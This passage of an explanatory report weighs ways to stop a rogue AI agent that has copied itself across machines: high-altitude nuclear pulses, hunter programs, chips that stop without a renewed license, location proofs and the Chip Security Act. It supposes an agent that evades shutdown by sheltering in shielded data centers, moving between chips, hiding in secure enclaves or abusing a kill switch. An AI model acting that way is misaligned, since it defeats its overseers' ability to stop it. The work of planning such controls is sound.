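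A shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety services, traffic control and industrial equipment. It would make most of the narrower ways to stop an agent harder, since a company may need the internet to revoke a credential, and outsiders usually need it to report abuse. When Facebook accidentally made its own network unreachable for about six hours in October 2021, the repair took longer because its engineers had lost many of the internal tools they normally used.

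### Nuclear pulses

A nuclear explosion high above the ground creates an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across an antenna one centimeter long. It weakens with distance, so only about 100,000 square kilometers beneath each explosion would receive more than 75 percent of the peak strength.

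Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

0.10 × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

The military could not set off overlapping explosions all at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses.

Even this might not destroy the agent's hardware. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large data centers may offer similar protection. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse might damage the power grid more than the chips. An agent in a shielded data center with generators could then keep running while the surrounding region had no electricity. Vermeer sees no practical way to measure the real effects without setting off such a pulse.

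Vermeer also warns that unless other countries were told in advance, the explosions would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and nuclear-armed countries might retaliate. He concludes that the pulses may not be a viable option and that cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better when officials know where an agent is.

In principle, the pulses could reach agents on every kind of hosting in the area, from home computers to data centers. They would also reach nearly everyone else's electronics, including the equipment people would need to fight any surviving copies.

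### Sending AI after the agent

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI program that could pursue an agent from machine to machine. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the agent needed. A "hunter/killer" would find the agent on each infected machine and delete it.

In 2003, somebody released Welchia, a much simpler program that did something similar. This worm removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both had used. Welchia showed that one program can spread and remove another, but its traffic overloaded many networks despite its helpful purpose. An AI agent might also change its behavior in response, which Blaster could not do.

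Vermeer calls the idea speculative because its designers could not yet say what such programs would technically require. Both kinds would have to break into computers and survive there. Digital vermin would also have to adapt quickly enough to compete with an agent trying to remove them. Ideally they would contain a kill switch so people could clean them up afterward, but the agent might find and use the switch.

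A hunter might need as much independence as the agent it was hunting, and people might then lose control of the hunter too. Restrictions that kept it under control could make it too weak to win. However, the hunter's operators could give it whole data centers, while the agent might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options.

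A hunter program could reach any personal, rented or decentralized machine it could break into. It could not read an agent sealed in a TEE, but it might be able to shut down the machine running the agent. The damage to other people could range from slow computers to a second program that nobody could stop.

None of these options would work reliably, so Vermeer recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on responses with other countries beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that led to similar advice. In four sessions, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted response plans and more resilient systems in place before such an attack.

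### Chips that stop without a license

The chip proposal avoids the need to reach every building during a crisis. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, suggested that data-center AI chips should work only with a valid license. The design in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a protected security module into every high-performance data-center AI chip.
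2. The manufacturer or a regulator issues an operating license for that particular chip, valid for a limited time.
3. The module checks that the license is current and that the chip has approved, up-to-date firmware, the basic software that controls it.
4. The owner obtains a new license before the old one expires.
5. If the license or firmware is out of date, the module blocks the chip from operating.

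The issuer can stop a chip without sending it a command by refusing to renew its license. The chip stops when the license expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar approach as "offline licensing". Because a license is a small piece of data, an owner could load it onto a chip that had no internet connection.

The length of the license determines how quickly the method works. If a license lasts 30 days and the issuer decides to stop a chip at a random time, the chip will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. A one-day license reduces the average to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the issuer's system could then stop every chip that depends on it.

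CNAS proposed licensing mainly as a way to enforce export controls on advanced chips. Licensing could also help against agents, but only in some cases. An agent that calls a remote model runs its harness on ordinary processors that need no license. Refusing to license the model company's chips would cut off all its customers. The company could instead refuse only that agent's requests.

Licensing could make the most difference against an agent that runs a large downloaded model on decentralized compute or with a host that ignores complaints. A license issuer could stop the chip without the machine owner's cooperation, even if a TEE hid the agent's code.

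The issuer would first need to know which chips the agent was using. Several customers may share those chips, and all of them would lose service. The agent might also move to other chips before the license expired. The system would largely not cover small models, since they can run on home computers and CNAS would apply it primarily to data-center chips.

Owners might also try to remove or bypass the module. CNAS acknowledges that commercial versions of these protections usually fail against a well-funded attacker with the chip in hand. It recommends first designing chips so that tampering leaves permanent evidence inspectors could find, then making later chips harder to tamper with. The cheap physical attack on TEEs in October 2025 shows that tamper resistance still needs much work.

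*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a more ambitious version. A separate "guarantee processor" on the device would let a chip's owner prove certain facts about what the chip had done and would do in future. Countries could then check whether others were keeping an agreement about AI. The proof about future behavior would be the part useful for stopping an agent, if the countries had agreed in advance on what the chips must refuse to run.

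### Proving where a chip is

Congress is considering a more limited measure, the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had been smuggled to countries that are not supposed to have them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods.

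A location signal could rely on the fact that no message travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometers from the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method works only if the key stays inside the chip, since a smuggler who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

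This would help locate hardware for a shutdown, but it would not show which program a chip was running or stop that program. The bill also would not help locate an agent on chips that had never left the United States. It should do little damage to other people's work, though customers may object to revealing where their chips are.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips and let it choose which kind. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random. A smuggler who knew when inspectors were coming could move the chips beforehand.

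The bill requires only methods that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so its effect could depend on what counts as feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic representative who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia neither put this in writing nor responded to requests for comment.

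Nvidia already sells a partial substitute called Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers control the tool, so it helps honest owners find missing chips, but smugglers have no reason to use it.

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills that Congress may add to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His support improved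 their chances, but they were not yet law.

### Is a chip kill switch itself a weakness?

Nvidia's main objection to kill switches is that building one into a chip would create a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. Its chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in August 2025 and compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government plan for encrypted phones that officials could unlock. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government later abandoned the plan.

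The concern is reasonable because one switch could affect many chips. An intruder who took control of it could stop hospitals, banks and factories that depend on AI. Foreign customers might also refuse to buy chips that another country's government could turn off.

CNAS argued in 2024 that chip controls do not require secret monitoring or insecure back doors. Companies already use many of the same features for other purposes. Apple uses them to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that intruders have not tampered with the chips in its data centers. CNAS also recommended that the US government pay outsiders to find flaws in the controls before relying on them.

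A license that expires is also safer than a switch that accepts a command to stop. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could create false licenses to keep forbidden chips running, but could not cancel licenses that owners already had. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licenses expired. Longer licenses would give the issuer more time to recover, but stopping an agent would also take longer.

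Several organizations could share the power to issue licenses. If each license needed signatures from any three of five organizations, three would have to refuse before a chip stopped. Requiring all five signatures would be riskier, because any one organization could then stop every chip by refusing.

These replies answer much of the objection to a secret switch controlled by one party, but a fault at the issuer or in the module could still stop chips doing useful work.

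### The chips already in use

No leading AI chip in general use appears to need a renewed operating license of this kind, so essentially all of the millions of AI chips already installed lack the mechanism. CNAS suggested adding an early form of licensing to exported chips through a firmware update. But an owner could refuse the update, and older chips don't have the proposed module that would force the chip to accept it.

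CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection. Replacing enough of the older chips could take about four more years. If the work began in early 2027, the new chips might become widespread between 2032 and 2035.

Old chips, those without a module, would become a smaller share of the total long before they disappeared. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a module, old chips would make up half of capacity after one year and an eighth after three. That decline might be enough to limit the largest training runs, but an agent needs far less hardware. Every million H100-class chips without a module would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, and an agent needs only one server.
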